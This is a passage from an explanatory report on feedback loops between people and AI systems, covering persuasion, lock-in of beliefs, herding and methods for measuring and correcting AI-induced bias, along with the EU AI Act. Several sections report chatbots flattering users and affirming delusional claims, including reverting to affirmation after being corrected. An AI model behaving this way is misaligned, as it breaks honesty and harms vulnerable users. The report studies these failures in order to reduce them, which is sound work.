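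The covert arguments moved people by only 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a hypothetical vote. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in this effect. At the end of the study, some people who had used the normal version had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. This moved them toward the chatbot's position by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

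The covert version mainly lacked opportunities to influence users. Only 60% of its users had at least one conversation that mentioned basic income, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to the service. If the whole effect came from those users, they moved by about 0.06 standard deviations, which is still small.

This is good evidence against slow, hidden drift on a subject people rarely raise. It is weaker evidence about sycophancy, because a chatbot that agrees with users can do so whenever they mention something they believe. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and the shift had faded to 0.10 three weeks later.

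Evidence about professional skills over longer periods is thinner. After hospitals introduced AI for colonoscopies, the share of procedures without AI in which experienced doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study was not randomized, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists other reasons for caution: the study covered only 19 doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and two related measures of detection did not fall significantly.

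### How a population could lock itself in

None of these studies included a full retraining loop. For that, most of the evidence comes from theory and simulation.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, propose that feedback between people and language models will eventually lock a population into false beliefs. In their model, one AI and many users try to estimate an unknown number:

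1. Each user takes a new measurement in every round, with some random error.
2. The AI combines the users' current beliefs and announces the result.
3. Each user combines the AI's answer with their own measurements.
4. The AI collects these updated beliefs, and the cycle repeats.

The user and the AI both double count evidence. The user treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, though it already reflects the user's earlier belief. The AI then treats the user's updated belief as new evidence, though the AI's earlier answer helped shape it.

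Whether this gets out of hand depends on how much the two sides trust each other. Let *N* be the number of participants including the AI, λ₁ the AI's trust in each user, and λ₂ each user's trust in the AI. A trust of 0.1 means treating a belief as if it rested on a tenth of the evidence claimed for it. The threshold is:

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

The left side is how much of the users' combined evidence comes back to them after one trip through the AI. With 100 users and one AI, *N* is 101:

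| Trust on each side | (*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ | Weight of an old measurement after ten trips (a new one counts as 1) | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.64 | 2.8 | Beliefs reach the truth |
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 11 | Beliefs reach the truth, with too much confidence along the way |
| 0.12 | 1.44 | 123 | Beliefs settle on a wrong value |

At 0.64, a measurement comes back at 64% of its original strength after one trip, 41% after two and 26% after three, so its total weight levels off at about 2.8 times its original weight. Nearly all measurements end up with the same extra weight, so new ones can still correct the average. At 1.44, each trip strengthens the old evidence by 44%. The earliest measurements soon outweigh all later ones, and their random error becomes a lasting bias.

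Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold, the population has no chance of settling on exactly the right number, but it can settle very close to it. Suppose each measurement is typically off by 10 units. The average of the first 100 is then typically off by about 1, so the population would usually lock in an error of roughly 1 at most. It would be far too confident in an answer that was fairly accurate. A large error requires something the model leaves out, such as a bias shared by most of the early measurements.

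The threshold also depends on the AI adding up everyone's evidence. If it gave each of 100 users a trust of 0.01, so that together they counted as one person, the left side would reduce to λ₂. Beliefs would then lock in only if users trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each individual less as a group grows, so having many users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

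### Simulated users and real chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with language models. They gave 100 agents, all running on GPT-4.1 nano, different opinions on a question from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played a trusted authority. In each round, it read and summarised all the agents' opinions, and the agents then updated their views. On all four questions tested, the agents' opinions ended up clustered near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On one question, the average rose from near the middle to about 0.9.

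This simulation shows that the loop can produce agreement without evidence, but the setup makes agreement likely. One model played everyone, the agents were told how much to trust the authority, and they received no new facts. A real test of lock-in would give the agents contrary evidence, which Qiu and colleagues say future simulations should include.

They also analysed 837,989 conversations between real users and ChatGPT models, collected over about a year from a website that gave people access to the models. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how far apart the concepts were. They focused on moral, political and religious concepts. They reasoned that if people and models were reinforcing each other's ideas, diversity should start falling faster when the site switched to a new model version trained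 on more recent human data.

On the main measure, it did so at all three switches they could test. The wider results are mixed:

- Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5.
- For the last GPT-3.5 switch, several other measures of diversity showed no significant drop, and one pointed towards an increase.
- When the researchers followed the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after new versions arrived, but only two did so significantly. The main measure narrowly missed (p = 0.07).

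If people with narrower interests joined the site after a switch, overall diversity would fall even though nobody's ideas had changed. The analysis of active users avoids this problem by following the same people over time, but the most active 1% may not resemble everyone else.

Even a real drop in diversity could have another cause. A new version may be better at some tasks or refuse more questions, and either could change what people type without changing what they believe. It is also unclear whether the new versions had learned from these users, or from people like them. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know what caused the drop. They suggest that AI companies run randomised trials, which would be a much better test.

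### How new information and slower updates help

In the lock-in model, users take measurements, but the AI cannot check them. Real AI systems can get information that doesn't come from people's opinions. For example, a coding model can learn from whether a program runs, and people can look up a claim or try out advice. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) discusses earlier modelling in which copying from an AI left the population no better off until people could relearn for themselves when a copied answer failed. Such checks are harder to find for moral or political questions.

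The speed of retraining may matter too. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model people who each start with one noisy estimate and then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of the people they listen to and with an AI's answer. The AI learns from what people currently believe:

next answer = ρ × present answer + (1 − ρ) × average of current beliefs

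The average can give some groups more weight than others. When ρ is close to 1, the AI changes slowly, and some weightings improve learning across a range of social networks. When ρ is too low, the AI mostly repeats beliefs it has just influenced, and no weighting reliably helps. In the model, separate AIs that each learn from one community or about one topic help in every environment.

In this model, people always end up agreeing, but how close they get to the plain average of their first estimates varies. Because no new information arrives after the start, the model can't show whether later evidence would correct a mistake. It suggests that a shared AI can make a population's beliefs more or less accurate depending on how the AI is built, whereas under the lock-in hypothesis, the eventual outcome is false beliefs.

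### Networks of people and AI

Some recent experiments put people and AI in the same network, where each new participant works from what earlier ones produced. These chains resemble a small-scale version of model generations, though the models aren't retrained. The experiments usually bring in new people each round, so they track how an idea changes as it is passed along rather than how a person changes over time.

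In *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026) filled a five-by-five grid with statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Over eight rounds, participants read the neighbouring statements, picked the one they thought the group would most likely agree with, and rewrote it. Final opinions were least polarised when half the participants were people and half were AI. Polarisation, measured as the variance of opinions coded −1, 0 or 1, was 0.20 in the mixed network, 0.45 with people only and an average of 0.36 with AI only.

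The researchers ran the human and mixed networks only once each. They ran the AI-only network 21 times, and its results varied so much that a gap of 0.25 between two single runs could easily be due to chance. Low polarisation also isn't necessarily good. In the mixed network, statements denying the link disappeared, which could be a sensible consensus or an early sign of lock-in, depending on whether those statements were wrong.

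Networks that mix people and AI can gain variety over time. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025), networks of people, AI or both passed on and changed short stories. The AI-only networks' stories were the most diverse at first but became less diverse over time. The mixed networks' stories started about as diverse as those from the human-only networks, gained the most diversity, and ended up the most diverse. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, argue that people and models search for ideas in different ways, so a mixture can produce more variety than either alone. They also accept that when individuals use AI to come up with ideas, each idea tends to be more novel while the ideas as a whole become more alike.

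Without people, the loop may be worse at correcting itself. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) repeated a well-known experiment in which people could see how often others had downloaded unfamiliar songs. In the original, early luck gave some songs a big advantage, but later choices moved back towards the songs preferred by people who chose independently. The new version used populations of AI agents, each running on one of 13 models, and showed them how many earlier agents had recommended each song.

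The agents followed the crowd much more than people had. When the songs appeared in random order with their counts, the agents' recommendations moved on average about nine times as far from their independent choices as people's had. When the most recommended songs came first, they moved about four times as far. The agents were also worse at recovering from early mistakes. The comparison is rough because people had listened to music while the agents read lyrics, and the human data were about 20 years old. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when the popular songs were listed first.

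## How to detect a loop and weaken it

An organisation that uses AI can run a small version of these trials on its own staff. It needs to know whether staff copy the AI's bias only while they can see its answers, or also carry it into decisions they make alone. Copying stops when the organisation corrects or removes the AI, but a learned bias can continue and enter labels that developers treat as independent.

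### Measuring copied and learned bias

The test uses cases whose right answers the organisation already knows:

1. Everyone judges some cases without AI, which gives a baseline.
2. A randomly chosen half of the group works with the AI, while the other half carries on without it.
3. Everyone judges new cases without AI.

In an invented example, 200 insurance assessors estimate repair costs from photos of damaged cars, and the AI's estimates tend to be too high. The table shows each group's average overestimate as a percentage of the final bill.

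| | Baseline, without AI | Middle round | Retest, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with AI in the middle round | 2% | 9% | 5% |
| Comparison group | 2% | 3% | 3% |

In the middle round, the overestimate rose by 7 points in the AI group and 1 point in the comparison group, so the AI added 6 points. At the retest, the overestimate was 3 points above baseline in the AI group and 1 point above in the comparison group. So 2 of the 6 points were learned bias, and the other 4 disappeared once the AI was removed.

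Without the comparison group, the organisation would have overestimated the learned bias, putting it at 3 points. A before-and-after comparison can also underestimate the bias. In the face experiment, people's bias faded as they practised alone, which could hide some of the bias that an AI had added.

The test needs a fair number of people. Suppose the change from baseline to retest has a standard deviation of 6 points across individuals. With 100 people in each group, the standard error of the 2-point result is √(6²/100 + 6²/100), or about 0.85, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 3.7 points. With 25 in each group, the standard error would be 1.7, so the same result could easily be due to chance, and finding no effect would be only weak evidence that none exists.

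The organisation should also assign cases to the three rounds at random, because otherwise a harder final round could look like a loss of skill. A second retest a few weeks later would show whether the learned bias lasts, which Vicente and Matute's single-session experiments could not test.

This measures only the human step. To measure a full round of retraining, a developer could train one copy of the model on the AI group's labels from the middle round and another on the comparison group's. Testing both copies on cases with known answers would show how much bias the AI group's labels add to the next version.

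### Saving people's first answers

Asking people to answer before they see the AI's suggestion doesn't reliably protect their final decision, as the experiments on two-step workflows found. It does let an organisation see what the suggestion changed. Suppose that staff and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI turns out to be right about 60 of them:

| | Cases | Staff switched to the AI's answer | Correct final answers |
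|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 60 | 45 | 45 |
| AI wrong | 40 | 20 | 20 |

The staff got 40 of these cases right at first and 65 right after seeing the AI's answers, so the advice helped. But 20 of the 35 remaining errors are on cases where the staff were right at first and then adopted the AI's wrong answers. If the AI's mistakes are biased in one direction, training the next model on those 20 labels will bias it the same way. A record of only the final answers wouldn't show which errors came from the AI.

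Collecting first answers takes time, but a sample may be enough. An organisation with 5,000 cases a month could collect them for a random 500, which would be enough to estimate the share of "yes" answers to within about 4 percentage points. The software should save each first answer without passing it to the model, which might otherwise repeat it.

A bigger weakness is that a first answer, though independent of the AI's answer to that case, can still be influenced by its answers to earlier cases. In the face experiment, people's first answers drifted towards the network's bias. If an organisation used its regular staff's first answers as the reference, the reference would gradually drift too. A better reference would be answers from a few people who don't use the AI for that task, or cases whose outcomes are known from other sources.

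### Evidence that doesn't depend on the user's guess

A conversation loop needs a different remedy, because the chatbot's evidence depends on what the user has said. In the rule-guessing experiment, random examples led about five times as many people to the right rule as the default chatbot did. Users can rarely get random examples for real questions, but they can ask without revealing their guess. For example, someone who suspects that a supplement is causing their headaches can ask what commonly causes headaches like theirs, without mentioning the supplement. They can also decide, before looking for evidence, which facts would change their mind.

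This cuts the link only if the guess stays out of the conversation. A memory feature or a leading question can let it in. Leaving it out also takes more effort than asking "could it be the supplement?", and many people won't like the answer. Warnings take less effort, but a warning about sycophancy changed people's opinion of the chatbot without changing its influence on them.

Developers can try to train the model to disagree more. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) argues that such training can damage a model's ability to change its answer when it should, such as when a user correctly points out that it counted a tax twice. In an invented example, a model gives in to 60% of wrong objections and accepts 90% of right ones. After training against sycophancy, it gives in to only 10% of wrong objections but accepts only 40% of right ones. A test that used only wrong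 objections would show a large improvement. But if users were right half the time, the model would respond correctly to 65% of objections both before and after training.

A model's disagreement may also not last. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, tried to correct chatbots midway through conversations with simulated users who voiced delusional claims. The corrections included telling the model to be honest, telling it that its replies had made the user more confident, and asking it to assess its own behaviour. After each correction, the models pushed back explicitly on the claims, but within a few turns, once the simulated user returned to the subject, they affirmed them again.

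When Luthra presented the claims outside the conversation, the same models criticised them correctly, so they had the knowledge to disagree. Luthra's best explanation, which the experiments didn't test, is that a model's earlier affirmations outweigh a brief correction. That fits the analysis of real chat logs, in which the chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest lasting influence on its delusional content. Most of Luthra's tests used a single model, Claude Haiku 5.5, and the samples were small.

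If the explanation is right, checking a claim in a new chat with memory off should work better than arguing with the chatbot in the old one. A product could automate this by sending the claim, without the rest of the conversation, to a second copy of the model. The product would still have to word the claim neutrally, and someone deep in a delusional spiral might not accept the answer.

Because chatbots can relapse, developers should also keep testing a remedy after it first appears to work. In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a language model grades replies to delusional statements, giving 0 for challenging the delusion, 1 for continuing without confirming or denying it, and 2 for agreeing or elaborating. Suppose a correction arrives after the second reply and the scores run 2, 2, 0, 1, 2, 2. A test that stopped at the third reply would count the correction as a success. An average score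 can also mislead, because a chatbot could average 1 by staying neutral throughout or by alternating between challenging the user and encouraging them.

Test results can also depend on how the test reaches the model. Automated tests usually go through the API, the channel that other software uses, while most people use an app or website. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared the two in 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, and found large differences in how the models behaved. In the chat interface, ChatGPT-5 reinforced delusions less than ChatGPT-4o did. The study averaged only 14 conversations for each combination of model and channel, and both models are now old, but the differences are still a good reason to repeat a successful API test in the product people use.

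### Keeping AI-influenced labels apart

In a retraining loop, the developer can keep AI-assisted answers out of the next model's training data. This requires recording, for every label, which suggestion the annotator saw, when they saw it, and which model version made it. The record should also mark cases where the AI deferred, since clinicians in the selective-prediction study reacted to the deferral notice itself.

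The simplest rule is to test models only on labels from people who saw no suggestions, since assisted labels can make a model look much better than it is, as they did for GPT-4 in the tagging experiment.

Developers can still use assisted labels to estimate how common a tag is if they correct for the effect of the suggestions. Suppose annotators with suggestions put a tag on 9% of 10,000 excerpts. Other annotators then label a random 500 of those excerpts without suggestions and use the tag on 3%, compared with 8% for the assisted annotators on the same 500. The suggestions therefore seem to have added about 5 points, so the corrected rate for the whole collection is about 4%, give or take roughly 2 points. This corrects the total but doesn't show which of the other 9,500 excerpts have the wrong tag. A developer who trains on individual labels would still need to exclude the assisted ones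 or give them less weight.

Labels made without AI suggestions cost more, and the people who make them may not be typical annotators. A company that wants annotators to work without suggestions could have the same recruitment problem as METR.

Unassisted labels can also be the source of the bias, as they were in the face experiment. A developer could have reduced that bias by discarding each person's early answers. Keeping labels apart stops a model from relearning its own errors from people, but it doesn't correct the errors people make alone.

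### Accepting some cases at random

In the loan example, the lender could check its low estimate for group B by making loans to a few applicants chosen at random. The standard error of the repayment rate it then observes is:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the true repayment rate and *n* is the number of loans. For B, the true rate is 80%:

| Random loans | Standard error | Range of results in about 95% of samples |
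|---|---|---|
| 25 | √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 8 points | 64% to 96% |
| 100 | √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 4 points | 72% to 88% |
| 400 | √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 2 points | 76% to 84% |

The lender's cut-off is a 70% repayment rate. With 25 loans, it could easily see a rate below the cut-off and keep refusing a group it should accept. With 100 loans, it would nearly always see a rate above the cut-off, because quadrupling the number of loans halves the standard error.

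The cost of the 100 random loans depends on whether the model's estimate was right. Suppose each repaid loan earns $300 and each default costs $700, so the lender breaks even when 70% of loans are repaid. If the true rate is 80%, the lender earns about $10,000 and finds a new group of profitable customers. If the true rate is 60%, as the model estimated, the lender loses about $10,000. The borrowers may lose more, since 40 of them will have defaulted on loans the model would have refused.

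A lender has to choose at random which refused applicants to try. If it tells staff to "try a few", they will probably pick promising ones, as the loan officer who picked 50 did, and record a higher repayment rate than the whole group would have.

Random acceptance does little harm when mistakes are minor, as when a music service occasionally plays a song it wouldn't otherwise recommend. In bail decisions or medicine, it may be defensible only for borderline cases, and then it provides evidence only about those cases.

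Random sampling also needs a lot of data to detect small differences. A police force could send some patrols to randomly chosen areas and compare areas using only what those patrols find. But if patrols find crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in another, each area would need about 7,500 random patrols before the 1-point gap was twice its standard error.

### Reweighting recorded outcomes

A lender doesn't have to give everyone the same chance of a loan. It can accept strong applicants automatically and others occasionally, then correct for this afterwards by giving each recorded case a weight:

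weight = 1 / chance of being observed

If similar applicants each have a 0.05 chance of getting a loan, about 5 in every 100 will have a recorded outcome. Each of those 5 represents 20 applicants, including 19 whose outcomes nobody saw, so each gets a weight of 1 / 0.05 = 20.

In another invented version of the loan example, 200 of 1,000 applicants from group B have a signed contract with a customer. The lender accepts all of them and a random 5% of the rest:

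| Applicants | Number | Chance of a loan | Loans | Repaid | Weight of each loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a contract | 200 | 1 | 200 | 180 | 1 |
| Without a contract | 800 | 0.05 | 40 | 31 | 20 |

The unweighted repayment rate in the record is 211 out of 240, or 88%. The weighted rate is (180 × 1 + 31 × 20) / (200 × 1 + 40 × 20), which is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. That matches the true rate here because the 40 random loans happened to represent the other applicants perfectly. In practice, the estimate would have a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

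Most of that uncertainty comes from the large weights. One more default among the 40 random loans would lower the estimate by 2 points, while one more among the 200 automatic loans would lower it by 0.1. Developers can cap the weights to make the estimate steadier, but this brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 10, the estimate would be about 82%.

Reweighting also requires the correct probability that each applicant gets a loan. A lender that makes loans by lottery knows these probabilities. If an officer picks 50 of 1,000 applicants by judgement, it would be a mistake to assume that each applicant had a 0.05 chance. All 50 loans would then get a weight of 20, so the weighted repayment rate would still be 90%. Reweighting can't correct for what the officer noticed but didn't record.

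Reweighting cannot recover cases that had no chance of being observed. The formula would require dividing by zero, and the record contains no outcomes for those cases. Suppose the lender automatically refuses applicants under 21, who make up 100 of another 1,000 applicants. Reweighting correctly shows that 80% of the other 900 would repay. The rate for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 72%, if none of the younger applicants would repay, to 82%, if all of them would. To narrow that range, the lender must either start lending to some of them or assume that they resemble people it has lent to.

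### Few remedies have been through a live loop

Researchers have studied reweighting and related remedies most in recommender systems. Stoecker and colleagues looked for methods in this field tested while the system kept learning from people's reactions. Such tests matter because a remedy can work in the first round and fail later. In a survey they cite, 115 of 127 studies tested systems offline, without considering updates to the model.

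The 24 studies in Stoecker and colleagues' review include 22 on recommender systems and 2 on other systems. Performance measures include things like how often people click, while fairness measures include things like how evenly recommendations are spread. The review's main table gives these counts:

| Where researchers tested the remedy | Performance only | Fairness only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
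| Simulation only | 6 | 3 | 5 | 14 |
| Live users only | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Simulation and live users | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Of the 24 studies, 10 tested a remedy on live users, and only 3 of those measured fairness. Five studies used reweighting, 2 of them with live users. Another 2 live studies used methods that deliberately explore uncertain options, which is similar to random acceptance but more targeted. Only 1 of these 4 live studies measured fairness as well as performance.

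Performance measures are a weak test of whether a remedy reduces bias. In a loop that makes popular items more popular, clicks can rise while the bias gets worse. Some studies test this better by measuring performance where the bias should do the most damage. For example, one study in the review measured results separately for newer items, which start with no click history. Popularity also isn't always an error, because a good song may deserve its larger audience.

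The live studies compared users who got the remedy with users who didn't. This comparison can understate the remedy's effect if both versions of the system learn from the same pool of reactions. The version with the remedy might collect reactions to neglected items, and the version without it would then learn from them too. The review includes a simulation study of this problem, known as symbiosis bias. Keeping the two groups' data separate avoids it but gives each version less to learn from.

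The review doesn't establish which remedy works best, since the studies used different measures and different systems. It probably also misses some live tests, because it relied mainly on one database and companies don't publish everything they try. Seventeen of the 24 studies had at least one author from industry, so companies have the means to run these tests. It would help a lot if they reported fairness along with clicks.

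### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers two of these problems, automation bias and feedback loops, in high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires providers (the companies that develop a system or put it on the market under their name) to supply the system in a way that lets the people overseeing it remain aware of automation bias. Those people must also be able to interpret and override the system's output, decide not to use the system, and stop it.

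Awareness is a weak safeguard, since warnings only partly protected people in Vicente and Matute's experiments. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The experiments on time pressure and the effort of correcting a suggestion support that argument, because employers control much of both. However, Article 14 does address design by requiring suitable interface tools, and it allows for oversight measures that deployers, the organisations using the system, carry out.

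For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, the Act also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Two checks should catch more random errors than one. But they will catch fewer shared errors if both people start from the system's answer, so it would help if at least one of them compared the pictures before seeing the system's match.

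Article 15(4) of the European Commission's text covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after release. It requires developers to reduce the risk "as far as possible" and take appropriate mitigation measures, but it doesn't name the measures or limit how much bias may remain. It also doesn't specify whether a system "continues to learn" if its developer retrains it every few months, which is how many retraining loops work.

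Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need for compliance were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a law firm's summary, the rules for high-risk systems now apply from these dates:

- **2 December 2027** for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, migration and access to essential services.
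- **2 August 2028** for AI systems built into products that other EU laws regulate.

A weaker duty already requires providers and deployers to take measures to support AI literacy among their staff (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026).

The European Union's 2026 amendments may also make loops easier to detect. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when this was strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The amendments extend that permission, with the same safeguards, to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems. To test whether a screening tool is shifting recruiters' choices by ethnicity, an employer needs data on ethnicity.
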